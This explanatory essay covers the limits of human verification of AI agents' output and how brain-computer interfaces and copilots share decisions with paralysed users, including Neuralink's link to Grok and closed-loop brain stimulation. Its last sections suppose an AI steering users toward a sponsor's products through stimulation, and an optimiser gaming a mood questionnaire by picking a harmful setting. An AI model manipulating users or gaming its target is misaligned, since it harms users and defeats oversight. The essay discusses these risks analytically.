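A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words. If their AI agents write a million words a day, or about twelve a second, the person can read 12% of them.

If a device doubled the person's reading speed with no loss of comprehension, they could read 240,000 words a day, or 24% of the agents' output. If that output then grew tenfold, to ten million words a day, the share would fall to 2.4%. To get back to 12%, the person would have to read 2,500 words a minute. Zheng and Meister note in the first version of their paper that speed readers can reach about 700, with some loss of comprehension, but even that speed would cover only 3.4%.

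Nobody supervises an organisation by reading everything it writes, and a person can likewise control an AI by setting a policy for it. They could then read a random sample of the output to check that the agents keep to the policy. A sample of 240,000 words out of ten million would give a good idea of the general quality, but it would have only a 2.4% chance of including a single hidden harmful instruction. In the Novelty Bottleneck model, a well-trusted agent can need less checking, but the experience needed to work out how far to trust it grows in proportion to the work.

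A more promising solution is to let machines do the checks that machines can do reliably. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this. When there is too much for people to check in full,

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*)

where *m* is the share of the checking that machines can do, *V* is the human capacity available, *G* is the number of items and *κ* is the human capacity each item uses up. In the example, if automatic tests covered 90% of the ten million words, a million would be left for the person. Someone reading at the doubled speed would get through 24% of those, so the share checked would be 92.4%. The tests therefore achieve far more than the faster reading does. But the person is now relying on the tests, and has to understand what they test for.

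It is uncertain how fast the output of real agents will grow. The best-known measure of AI progress tracks the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete, rather than how much it produces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers.

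A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year, the same factor as in the reading example, but here it applies to task length rather than speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A longer horizon means that a single piece of work can contain more decisions that nobody has looked at, not that it contains more words. Thomas Kwa warned in a post for METR (2026) that as horizons lengthen, AIs will probably fail in more complex ways that take more human labour to fix each time.

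The trend may not carry over directly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon was also growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, people have more time to adapt, but they would still fall behind eventually because human reading speed isn't growing.

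### Understanding is the slow part

Offices have already tried a rough version of Musk's experiment, without implants. A person who asks an AI to draft a report no longer has to type it, so typing speed no longer limits them. According to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), the limit is then the time and concentration it takes to verify the text. This problem is especially acute in healthcare and milder in software, where automated tests do much of the checking. If slow output had been limiting people's control, removing the typing should have given them more control, but it has left them responsible for more text.

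*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses Musk's word "bandwidth" too, arguing that the scarce resource in an economy full of AI agents will be "human verification bandwidth", the capacity to check what the agents did and take responsibility for it. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying can fall. The model is theoretical, and some results are far easier to check than to produce, but electrodes don't obviously increase people's capacity to verify.

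More accurate AI would not necessarily make the checking easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so the remaining mistakes get harder to catch as the output improves. Higher volume can also cancel out the gain in accuracy. If AI helps applicants send three times as many applications to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

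*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, delegating it and checking the result, or delegating it unchecked. In the model, workers who are poor at checking tend to stop checking altogether when time is short. A brain link that let people give more orders per hour, but not judge more results, could have the same effect by leaving less time to check each one.

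Catalini and colleagues include human augmentation among the ways to increase verification capacity, and an implant that improved people's judgement would be a strong reason to merge. But delivering information faster would not be enough, because people seem to think through hard problems one step at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another. Showing a grandmaster ten lines at once would therefore not get them analysed ten times as fast. Jiang argues that physical skills such as playing the piano cannot simply be uploaded, since they depend on training a particular brain and body together, but leaves open whether a device could ever write factual knowledge into the brain. Even if one could, a person who suddenly believed that the AI's plan was sound would still need to check it.

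### People who cannot speak or move

Some people do lose control because they can't communicate quickly. Zheng and Meister recommend voice commands for most paralysed patients, because most can hear and speak, and a few words are enough to direct a helpful robot. But voice commands don't help people who have lost the ability to speak, as people with the motor neurone disease ALS often do. The implants that Zheng and Meister cite had decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute by 2021 and attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute by 2023. By their method, these rates are 1.5 and about 5 bits per second, which is slower than a typist but a large improvement for someone with no other fluent way to communicate.

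More bandwidth also gives a paralysed person finer control of a robotic arm. Jiang describes a low-bandwidth system as one that can distinguish only a few commands, such as left, right, click and stop. A higher-bandwidth system can estimate the path, speed and force of the movement a person intends, and the person can correct the movement while the arm is moving. Adding a sense of touch through electrodes in the brain has already improved people's control of a robotic arm.

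Angle objects to Zheng and Meister's suggestion that a robot could do most of this from a brief request. He argues that people who can move would not permanently hand their bodies over to an AI, and that disabled people shouldn't have to accept that either. His company would benefit if everyone agreed, but his point about control is fair, because someone guiding her own arm can change her mind while reaching for a glass.

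Speech may matter even more, because a person who can only signal yes or no depends on whoever chooses the questions. If she can speak at 62 words a minute, she can ask questions of her own.

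## When a brain interface guesses what its user wants, whose decision is it?

When a patient writes through a brain interface, software partly guesses the words. The implant or headset records electrical activity that accompanies an attempt to speak or move, not a finished sentence or a wish, and a program works out what the person was probably trying to do. A device that only reads the brain can't change what its user wants by stimulating neurons, but it can misread the user and do something that nobody chose.

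### From electrodes to action

A brain interface usually has four parts that work in sequence. The first two, the electrodes and the decoder, work much as they do for Arbaugh, though some decoders estimate speech sounds instead of movements. The third is a program that adjusts the decoder's estimate to fit what people usually say or do in the circumstances. For text this program is a language model, and for movement it is a copilot, an AI that infers the user's goal and helps complete the action. The last part is a machine that carries out the result, for example by moving a cursor, playing speech through a loudspeaker or closing a robotic hand.

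The electrodes and decoder work in a fraction of a second, during which the user can't confirm or cancel anything. The user can object only once a result is visible, and only if the machine waits before acting on it.

The language model or copilot relies on information that didn't come from the user's brain. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, give the example of someone who wants a drink. A camera shows a cup on the table, the copilot has the background knowledge that people usually raise cups to their mouths, and the decoder has detected a rough command to move forward. Together these suggest that the person wants to drink, so the copilot can grip the cup with suitable force and bring it over. The brain signal alone would be far too crude to guide the arm.

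### Water or crisps

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much of such a decision comes from the person. For a brain interface it is:

P(goal | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal | context)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of a goal, given the signal and the context, is proportional to how likely that signal would be if the person had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was from the context alone. (This assumes that the context affects the signal only through the goal.)

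Suppose a glass of water and a packet of crisps are on the table. The time of day and the user's habits make water 90% likely and crisps 10%, but today she wants crisps. If her brain signal favours crisps by 50 to 1, crisps get a weight of 50 × 0.10 = 5 and water gets 1 × 0.90 = 0.9. The probability of crisps is then 5/5.9, or 85%, and the arm fetches them. If the signal is noisier and favours crisps by only 3 to 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of crisps is then 25%, so the arm fetches water even though her brain activity pointed to crisps.

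She needs a signal stronger than 9 to 1 to overrule the context. If her headset never does better than 3 to 1, she will get water every time, whatever she wants. The arm will still be right 90% of the time, because she wants water on nine days out of ten. Software that ignored the context would sometimes bring her crisps, but if a 3-to-1 signal points to the right item three times in four, it would be right on only 75% of days. An engineer who wanted the most accurate arm would therefore choose the version that gives the user no control over what it brings.

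The arm could instead wait for more evidence. Three independent readings that each favour crisps 3 to 1 would together favour them 27 to 1, raising the probability of crisps to 75%. In practice this would take longer, because much of the noise in one reading is still there in the next. The arm could also ask "Crisps?" whenever it would otherwise rely heavily on the context, provided the user has a more reliable way to answer.

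Neither remedy helps with a goal that the software has left out. If she wants the arm to open the window but the software gives that goal a probability of zero, no signal is strong enough to change the result, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

### A copilot for an EEG cap

The issue matters most for worn devices, because their noisier signals leave more of the decision to the context. Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published the best-known test of a copilot for a worn device in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that four people wore EEG caps, three without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. To steer, he attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the decoder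 turned these into left, right, up and down respectively. The other three actually moved their hands and feet.

In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot received the decoder's output and the cursor's position, but not the EEG itself. It estimated the probability that each target was the intended one and pulled the cursor towards the targets in proportion to those probabilities. The researchers had trained it on simulated users, rewarding it for moving the cursor towards the correct target.

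In the published figures, given in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the unimpaired participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. The 2024 preprint helps to explain the gain. The copilot made the cursor's path straighter but didn't significantly shorten the time it took to first touch the target. It cut the median time to settle on the target after that from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. This is reassuring, because the copilot helped most once the participant had already reached the target, when there was least doubt about which one they meant.

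In the other task, participants steered a robotic arm above a table with four coloured blocks and four crosses, which a camera system located. UCLA's announcement describes the AI as inferring what users intended, but the arm's copilot mostly followed a simpler rule. When the gripper came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the copilot picked the block up, and when a gripper holding a block came that close to a cross, the copilot put the block down. The paralysed man couldn't do the task without the copilot. With it, he moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes, and across his attempts 93% of the blocks ended up in the right place.

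The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, includes results for an easier task with one block and one cross. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63. His low success rate on the easy task, despite doing so well on the longer, harder one, is probably due in part to a time limit of 40 seconds for each half. Picking up a wrong block also ended an easy attempt. In the longer task he could put the block back and try again, and being able to undo mistakes can make up for a good deal of noise in the signal.

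The copilot also took away a chance to cancel. Without it, participants had to hold the arm near a block for four seconds before the arm tried to grasp it, which was slow but gave them time to move away. With the copilot, passing close to a block was enough to trigger an attempt. An unintended grasp does no harm with small blocks, but someone reaching past a bottle of pills might want the pause.

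Lee and colleagues point out that a copilot can't help with free drawing because there is no set of likely targets, so the system works like an ordinary brain interface without AI. The same would be true of any other task the designers had not anticipated. A user with a weak brain signal would find the anticipated tasks easy and the rest slow or impossible, and might gradually stop attempting the rest.

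The study could not show whether a copilot overrides unusual wishes, because the experimenters told participants which target or block to aim for, and no context made one target more likely than another. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the study had only one patient and that its tasks did not imitate daily life. The researchers had also tried two other people with paraplegia, but did not continue with them because their EEG did not distinguish attempted leg movements well enough.

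Fernández thinks this kind of assistance helps users without taking control away from them. Lee and colleagues are more cautious about the stronger copilots they expect in future, and warn that sharing control may frustrate users and reduce their autonomy.

### Feeling in control, and wanting help

Users may be unable to tell how much a copilot is doing. In *Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions* (2015), Nathan Evans and colleagues altered the movement people saw while using a brain interface. Participants generally felt less in control when the movement they saw differed from what the decoder had read. But when the alteration corrected a movement they were controlling badly, they could feel more in control, and larger corrections could strengthen that feeling.

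A copilot makes this kind of correction, so its users could come to feel more skilful as it took over more of the work. As in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people's feelings are a poor guide to how much they decide. A better test would be to give users an unlikely goal, such as getting crisps, and count how often they achieve it.

Users' own reports are the best evidence of how much help they want. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, argue that many existing systems are so automated that users feel less empowered. They built a system for a shared kitchen in which people direct mobile robots through EEG, muscle signals and eye tracking. Its three levels of help are assisted steering, shared control and full automation. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial that discusses the system,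 reports that more automation considerably reduced users' workload without lowering task accuracy.

In a 2012 study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robotic arm with no brain interface, either manually or in an automatic mode. The automatic mode took less effort, but the people who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied.

There is too little evidence to say what most users of brain interfaces would prefer, and the same person may want different things on different days. Letting users set the level of help seems the safest design. A user who chooses full automation for the washing-up because she is tired is still deciding how to spend her evening, and she can change the setting tomorrow.

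Kao's laboratory has also proposed a copilot that steps in only when its action would be better than the user's for every goal the user might have. Lee and colleagues call this interventional assistance. Such a copilot could stop the arm from hitting the table, which would be a mistake whether the user wanted the water or the crisps, but it would leave that choice to the user.

### Speech implants

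Implants can record from individual neurons, which gives the software much better evidence of what the user intends. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for 19 months. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. Language models then use a 125,000-word vocabulary to find the most likely sentence.

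Bayes' rule applies here too, with the language model supplying the context. "Son" and "sun" sound the same, so even a perfect reading of the sounds could not distinguish them. The choice depends entirely on the rest of the sentence, which is usually enough. But a language model also gives ordinary sentences a higher probability than strange ones, so the interface is more likely to make mistakes when someone wants to say something strange.

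When Harrell copied sentences from a screen, the system got 99.2% of words right. His own sentences at home averaged 10.7 words, so at that accuracy about 92% of them should have been entirely correct, but 53.3% were. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7% were wrong. The gap arose partly because he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which tired him less but was less accurate even in the copying test, at 96.5%. Fatigue and long sentences also lowered accuracy.

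The errors can be hard for other people to notice because the language model turns uncertain sounds into fluent English rather than garbled speech that would make a listener ask again. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, but a listener who didn't know him might have believed it.

Harrell can catch such errors because he reviews the words before the computer speaks them. They appear on the screen as he attempts them. When he finishes, he can correct them, rate them and decide whether the computer should say them aloud in a synthetic version of his old voice. He usually does this by looking at buttons, so an error in decoding his speech can't also trigger the button that approves it. The system learns only from prompted sentences and from ones he has confirmed as correct.

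Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, recommend this kind of separate, highly reliable signal for approving messages. They discuss the worry that a language model could change what a person meant to say to match the statistics of other people's sentences. They answer that decoding without a language model is so inaccurate that the output would be even further from what the person meant. That is convincing as long as the model works like autocorrect. If it worked like autocomplete and finished sentences the user had only begun, the user would be giving up control for speed. Sankaran and colleagues think each user should choose the balance between the two, and they point out that someone giving legal testimony may need more certainty than someone chatting with a friend.

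What the user would do without the machine also matters. Before the implant, Harrell communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to understand his damaged speech, or at 6.3 by typing with a head-controlled mouse. His interpreters also had to guess what he meant. With the implant he averages 56 words a minute, can check the machine's guess before anyone hears it, and has kept a full-time job. He has more say over his own words than before, whatever the language model contributes.

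### Inner speech and a mental password

Harrell has to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with ALS. A device that read imagined speech would avoid the effort, but it might also pick up thoughts the user wanted to keep private. The Stanford-led study *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examined both possibilities in four people with implants.

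Researchers found that inner speech looks much like a weaker version of attempted speech in the same part of the brain. With a large vocabulary, their decoder got between 26% and 54% of imagined words wrong, depending on the person and the session. It could also pick up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quote, for instance, the output was mostly gibberish.

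With attempted speech, the effort to move the mouth is a kind of confirmation that the user means to speak. The researchers found a pattern of brain activity that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it, and they trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it in live use.

A device designed to read inner speech can't use that difference, so the researchers tested a mental password instead. The system decodes nothing until the user thinks of a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, it was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had thought of the keyword.

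A password lets the user decide when the device listens, but it doesn't show which of the thoughts that follow she wants to say aloud. Because the device gets about a quarter to half of the words wrong, she would also need to see each sentence before the computer spoke it. So a device that decodes inner speech would still need a separate step for her to approve each message.

### Neuralink connects an implant to Grok

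By January 2026, 21 people had enrolled in Neuralink's trials, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company's early work focused mainly on moving cursors, but it is also running a trial to restore speech. In September it released a video of a participant with ALS, Kenneth Shock, telling his partner "I love you". The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that he started the system, thought of the phrase and confirmed it, and then a synthetic voice similar to his old one spoke it. He therefore had a chance to stop before the computer spoke.

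The company's October prototypes required fewer such steps. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* that during a three-day programming session, engineers built a system that detects when the user is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press buttons to start and stop. They also fed the decoded speech straight into a phone's microphone during calls. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), Shock used this to phone his wife for the first time in seven years.

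Both changes make conversation more natural, which matters a lot on the phone. But if speech goes out as he produces it, he can't take back a wrong word before his wife hears it. Sankaran and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that with instant speech the user has to correct a mistake by saying something more, as people do in ordinary conversation.

Another of the October prototypes connects the implant to Grok, the AI model from Musk's AI business. The user silently says "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on the computer. In the demonstration, the agent took over the screen and opened YouTube. According to 凤凰网, someone moving a cursor may need dozens of small actions to finish a task and has to watch all of them, whereas the agent works out the steps itself from a single stated intention.

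This is the closest anyone has come to Musk's picture of AI as an extra layer of the mind, but the implant turns attempted speech into a command, which Grok receives much as it would from a keyboard. If Shock asks for YouTube, opening it is his decision, even though Grok does the clicking.

He has less control over the details and fewer chances to stop. With the cursor he could change his mind before every click. Гоменюк mentions no point at which the user approves Grok's plan, though a finished product might well include one. Harrell's results suggest why it should, since nearly 47% of his sentences at home contained some error before he corrected them. That figure doesn't predict Neuralink's error rate, because short commands to an agent should be easier to decode than conversation and Neuralink uses a different decoder. But a friend who hears a wrong word can ask what the speaker meant,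 while an agent might send an email before the user can correct the mistake.

The prototype could show the decoded command and wait for approval before doing anything hard to reverse, such as spending money or deleting a file. Opening a video doesn't need approval. The user could decide in advance which actions need approval, and would then be controlling the agent through a policy.

### Implants, caps and wristbands

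Implants give clearer and more precise signals, while worn devices are cheaper and more comfortable (Nazeer, Noori and Khan, 2026, *Integrative approaches with BCI and robotics for improved human interaction*). Wristbands avoid some of this trade-off by reading the electrical activity of muscles. They are not brain-computer interfaces in the strict sense, because they pick up the command after it has left the brain. In 2025 a team at Meta reported in *Nature* that people wearing one could write 20.9 words a minute by making handwriting movements without a pen.

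| Device | Signal | Removal | What the AI usually contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | Clear enough for speech and for fine cursor control | Needs surgery, though a user or carer may be able to switch it off | Chooses words that fit the decoded sounds |
| EEG cap | Blurred by the skull, often enough for only a few commands | Easy, but a paralysed user may need a carer | Infers the target and completes the movement |
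| Wristband | Clear, but needs working nerves to the wrist | Easy for most users | Recognises gestures or handwriting |

A wristband seems the better choice for people who can move their hands and want to direct a machine without a keyboard. It carries no surgical risk and leaves the AI less to guess than a cap does. It is of little use to people whose wrist muscles receive no signals.

Taking off an EEG cap stops it, but someone who depends on the cap to communicate may find it hard to refuse, because she would lose her voice. Harrell's implant connects to the computer by a cable, which his carers attach each day, and he can turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving any data. From hour to hour, those controls matter more to him than whether a surgeon could remove the electrodes, but they leave open what a company could do with a wireless implant.

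Of the five conditions, implants do better than caps on whether the user's choice makes a difference, because a strong signal from an implant can override a misleading context, whereas a cap's weaker signal may change nothing. But a patient with a good cap and a dependable way to say no could have more control than one whose implant sends commands straight to an agent.

With both kinds of device, the user's wishes are largely independent of the software. The user wants crisps before the software gets involved, and a device that only reads the brain cannot directly change that wish. The user's wishes become less independent if the interface starts to suggest sentences, or if the user comes to rely on an agent for information about what to do next.

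Both are hard for users to understand. When the arm brings water, the user can see the mistake but can't tell whether the signal was poor or the software relied too heavily on her habits, so she doesn't know whether to concentrate harder or change the settings. Harrell can adjust his cursor's speed and click sensitivity, and can turn off the profanity filter. A copilot could similarly let users adjust how much weight it gives to context.

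A user's power to stop or undo an action depends more on the interface's design than on where the electrodes are. Harrell can correct a sentence before the computer speaks it, and the paralysed man in the UCLA study could put a wrong block back. Users lose part of that power when the device grasps automatically or speaks instantly, whether they wear a cap or have an implant.

Durability may be the hardest condition to meet, because signal quality depends on the user's state. The paralysed man had strong phantom pain on one day of the UCLA study, and the researchers couldn't train a good decoder or complete the session. Harrell's implant kept working for 19 months, but his tiredness affected it too. A system that relies on context whenever the signal is weak would make the most decisions for the user on those days. Its performance might hardly drop, so the user and her carers would have little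 reason to notice that she had stopped making the decisions.

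## What changes when a device can write to the brain, and who holds that access?

If an assistive arm brings water to someone who wants crisps, she can see the mistake. A device that could also stimulate her brain might remove the mismatch by making her want water instead. The arm would then pass any test that compared its actions with her wishes.

No existing device can do this, but the example shows why writing to the brain is fundamentally different from reading it. A device that only reads may misinterpret its user, but she can still judge the result because the device hasn't altered her mind. Stimulation can change that judgment. Drugs and alcohol do this too, but a pill can't adjust its own dose from second to second in response to brain activity, and nobody can alter it remotely once the patient has swallowed it.

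### What stimulation can do today

Electrodes that stimulate the part of the cortex that handles touch can give a paralysed person simple sensations, such as pressure or tingling, that seem to come from a particular finger. Researchers have used this method to give users of robotic arms a sense of touch.

Artificial vision is cruder. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that a third blind patient has received a wireless implant in the visual cortex. Its developers compare the result to seeing the world through the holes of a colander. Patients can't recognise faces with it, and they still need a cane or a guide dog. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would also send camera images to the visual cortex. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that on December 3 the company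 was still preparing to implant the first one in a person.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) can affect mood as well as movement, though nobody can use it to insert a belief. Surgeons place electrodes several centimetres into the brain, and a stimulator under the skin of the chest sends pulses through them, often more than 100 a second. Doctors use it mainly to treat Parkinson's disease, where it can calm a tremor. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, which is about a centimetre long. The part of it that deals with movement lies next to parts that deal with emotion and decisions. The current affects all the tissue around an electrode and can spread from one part to the next.

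Most deep brain stimulation (DBS) runs constantly. A closed-loop device instead reads brain activity and stimulates in response, without the user deciding each time. One closed-loop implant for epilepsy, on sale in the United States since 2013, detects activity that looks like the start of a seizure and delivers a short burst of current. It may do this hundreds of times a day, usually without the patient feeling anything.

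The evidence for depression is thinner. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients into remission* (2026) describes a closed-loop trial in people whom other treatments had not helped. The trial had no control group. This is a serious weakness because two earlier controlled trials of constant stimulation for depression found no significant advantage over sham treatment.

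### One closed loop, step by step

The adaptive version of DBS for Parkinson's shows how a loop works.

1. *Sense.* The electrode records a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second, called beta, which tends to be stronger when the patient is stiff and slow.
2. *Classify.* The device compares the strength of the rhythm with two thresholds that a clinician has set.
3. *Stimulate.* If beta is above the upper threshold, the device raises the current. If beta is below the lower one, it reduces the current, and in between it makes no change. The clinician also sets a minimum and a maximum.
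4. *Adapt.* The clinician reviews the results and changes the thresholds. In more ambitious designs, a learning program would revise the rule by itself.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients who spent two weeks on adaptive stimulation and two on constant stimulation. Overall well-being was better on the adaptive setting, and six patients chose to keep it, though all eight knew which setting they were on. The device sometimes adapted to electrical interference instead of brain activity.

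A 2026 essay, *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, describes self-revising programs as the dominant approach to adaptive stimulation, but the commercial device in that study used two thresholds. A clinician can read those and see why the current rose. The essay warns that a program that keeps revising its own rule could drift, without anyone noticing, from the behaviour doctors had tested.

The patient makes no decisions while the loop runs, but this need not reduce her control. She has chosen a policy of suppressing the stiffness, and she can tell whether it is working. If the loop regulates her mood, it is harder for her to tell whether it is working.

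### When the setting changes the patient's judgment

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's and no psychiatric history. Fifteen minutes after a change to his stimulator settings, he was flailing his arms and couldn't stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric. At home he behaved impulsively, and he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. Another neurologist changed the settings, and the symptoms went away.

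Two weeks later his doctors repeated the test on video. He was calm at first and scored 51 on a mood questionnaire where lower scores mean a better mood. When they switched on one more contact on the left electrode, he immediately became ecstatic, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score fell to −4. It rose to 46 after they restored the old settings. Such episodes of elevated mood occur in roughly 4% to 15% of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in this area.

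He still had some judgment. He described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". But during the first episode he would have been a poor judge of whether the new settings suited him.

Patients may also like the change. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience* reports interviews with 18 people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Seven had experienced periods of unusually high mood and energy after a change of settings, typically lasting about two days. Most enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much.

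Lasting changes are harder to attribute to the device. Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, reviewed 16 studies. In one, the share of patients with apathy rose from 3% before surgery to 25% about six years later. But doctors usually reduce patients' Parkinson's medication after the operation, which can itself cause apathy, and the disease gets worse over time. One study found that most impulse control disorders became less common, probably because patients were taking less of the medication that can cause them, but another found slightly more impulsivity after a year.

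### Patients who gained control

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that DBS does not commonly turn people into someone else. Before surgery, Parkinson's patients named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing and rated each one. They rated them again six and twelve months after the operation. Of the 49 who completed the study, 23 had meaningfully more of at least one of these characteristics at six months, and four had less.

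Care partners, most of them spouses, gave separate ratings and reported much the same pattern. Their ratings matter because a sceptic could question those given by people with electrodes in their brains.

A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 DBS patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 close relatives thought the patients had become more neurotic. Both groups were comparing the present with their memories of the time before treatment, which half of the patients had started at least four years earlier, so disease progression could explain much of the difference. The study by Merner and colleagues is more convincing because it recorded beforehand what patients valued, although it ended too early to detect apathy that develops over six years.

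DBS patients can usually turn the stimulator on or off, while the clinic chooses the settings. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) found that their 52 Parkinson's patients came to want less say over the settings, even as they felt more in control of their lives. The researchers had expected them to want more say over time. In the 39 cases with full interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 54% before surgery to 77% six months after it. Many said they trusted the team or didn't feel qualified. Neither the drop in desired control over the settings nor the rise in felt control over their lives was related to how much their movement had improved, so it is unclear what caused these changes.

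*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers. Patients who had benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness. Depression had already distorted their judgment, so a fair assessment compares their state under stimulation with their depressed state rather than with a mind unaffected by illness.

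An implant can change how people see themselves without stimulating the brain. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in an Australian trial of implants that predicted epileptic seizures. The implant sent its forecast to a handheld device, and the patient decided whether to take medication or get somewhere safe. Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One of these four said the device "became me" and that with it she could do anything. A fifth patient ignored the warnings. The sixth said the constant beeping and red lights made her feel that she had no control, and she became depressed.

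All six kept the final decision, so their different feelings don't show that some had more actual control than others. But a reliable warning gives people more options. The woman who felt at one with her device said she could now bake and take a bath safely.

### Could an AI nudge its user?

The fear is that an AI could read a person's emotional state and stimulate their brain to serve the AI's own target. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) suggest that it could steer people towards choices that benefit third parties, or induce emotions for commercial gain. This scenario is part established fact and part guesswork.

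Doctors have shown that brain stimulation can change mood within moments. It can also affect choices in a general way. In one study that Pomes and colleagues reviewed, patients took fewer risks in a gambling task while the stimulation was on. Nobody has shown that stimulation can make a person favour a particular product or politician, and present electrodes are probably far too coarse to do so directly. An indirect route is more plausible. Rats learn to prefer places where they have received rewarding brain stimulation, and an AI might similarly teach a person to prefer a sponsor's product by lifting her mood whenever she looked at it. No one has tested this on people's everyday choices.

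It is uncertain whether she would notice. The man in the video case denied his euphoria, but it was obvious to the people around him. A small, slow change would be harder to spot. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves for the machine's errors. One got cross with himself for not concentrating. People with this habit might well mistake a device's influence for their own change of mind, though that is an extrapolation from devices that sent commands out of the brain.

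An AI could harm a patient without bad intentions or a sponsor. Suppose a learning program controlled the electrodes of the man in the video and was set to get the best possible score on his mood questionnaire. It would select the setting that scored −4 rather than 46, which was the one in which he grabbed an examiner's leg. The questionnaire is a reasonable measure of mood as long as the device can't change the answers except by making the patient well. AI systems in other fields have often found unintended ways to score well on a target. There is no documented case of a brain implant doing so, and the two-threshold device for Parkinson's couldn't, because it has no mood target and doesn't revise its own rule.

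### Would a loyal AI catch it?

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must legally put a client's interests first because the client can't easily check the work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose the same duties for AI in brain devices. The duty of loyalty would forbid the AI from putting profit or other people's interests above the user's. The duty of care would require testing and respect for the user's autonomy, and the duty of confidentiality would restrict who gets the user's brain data.

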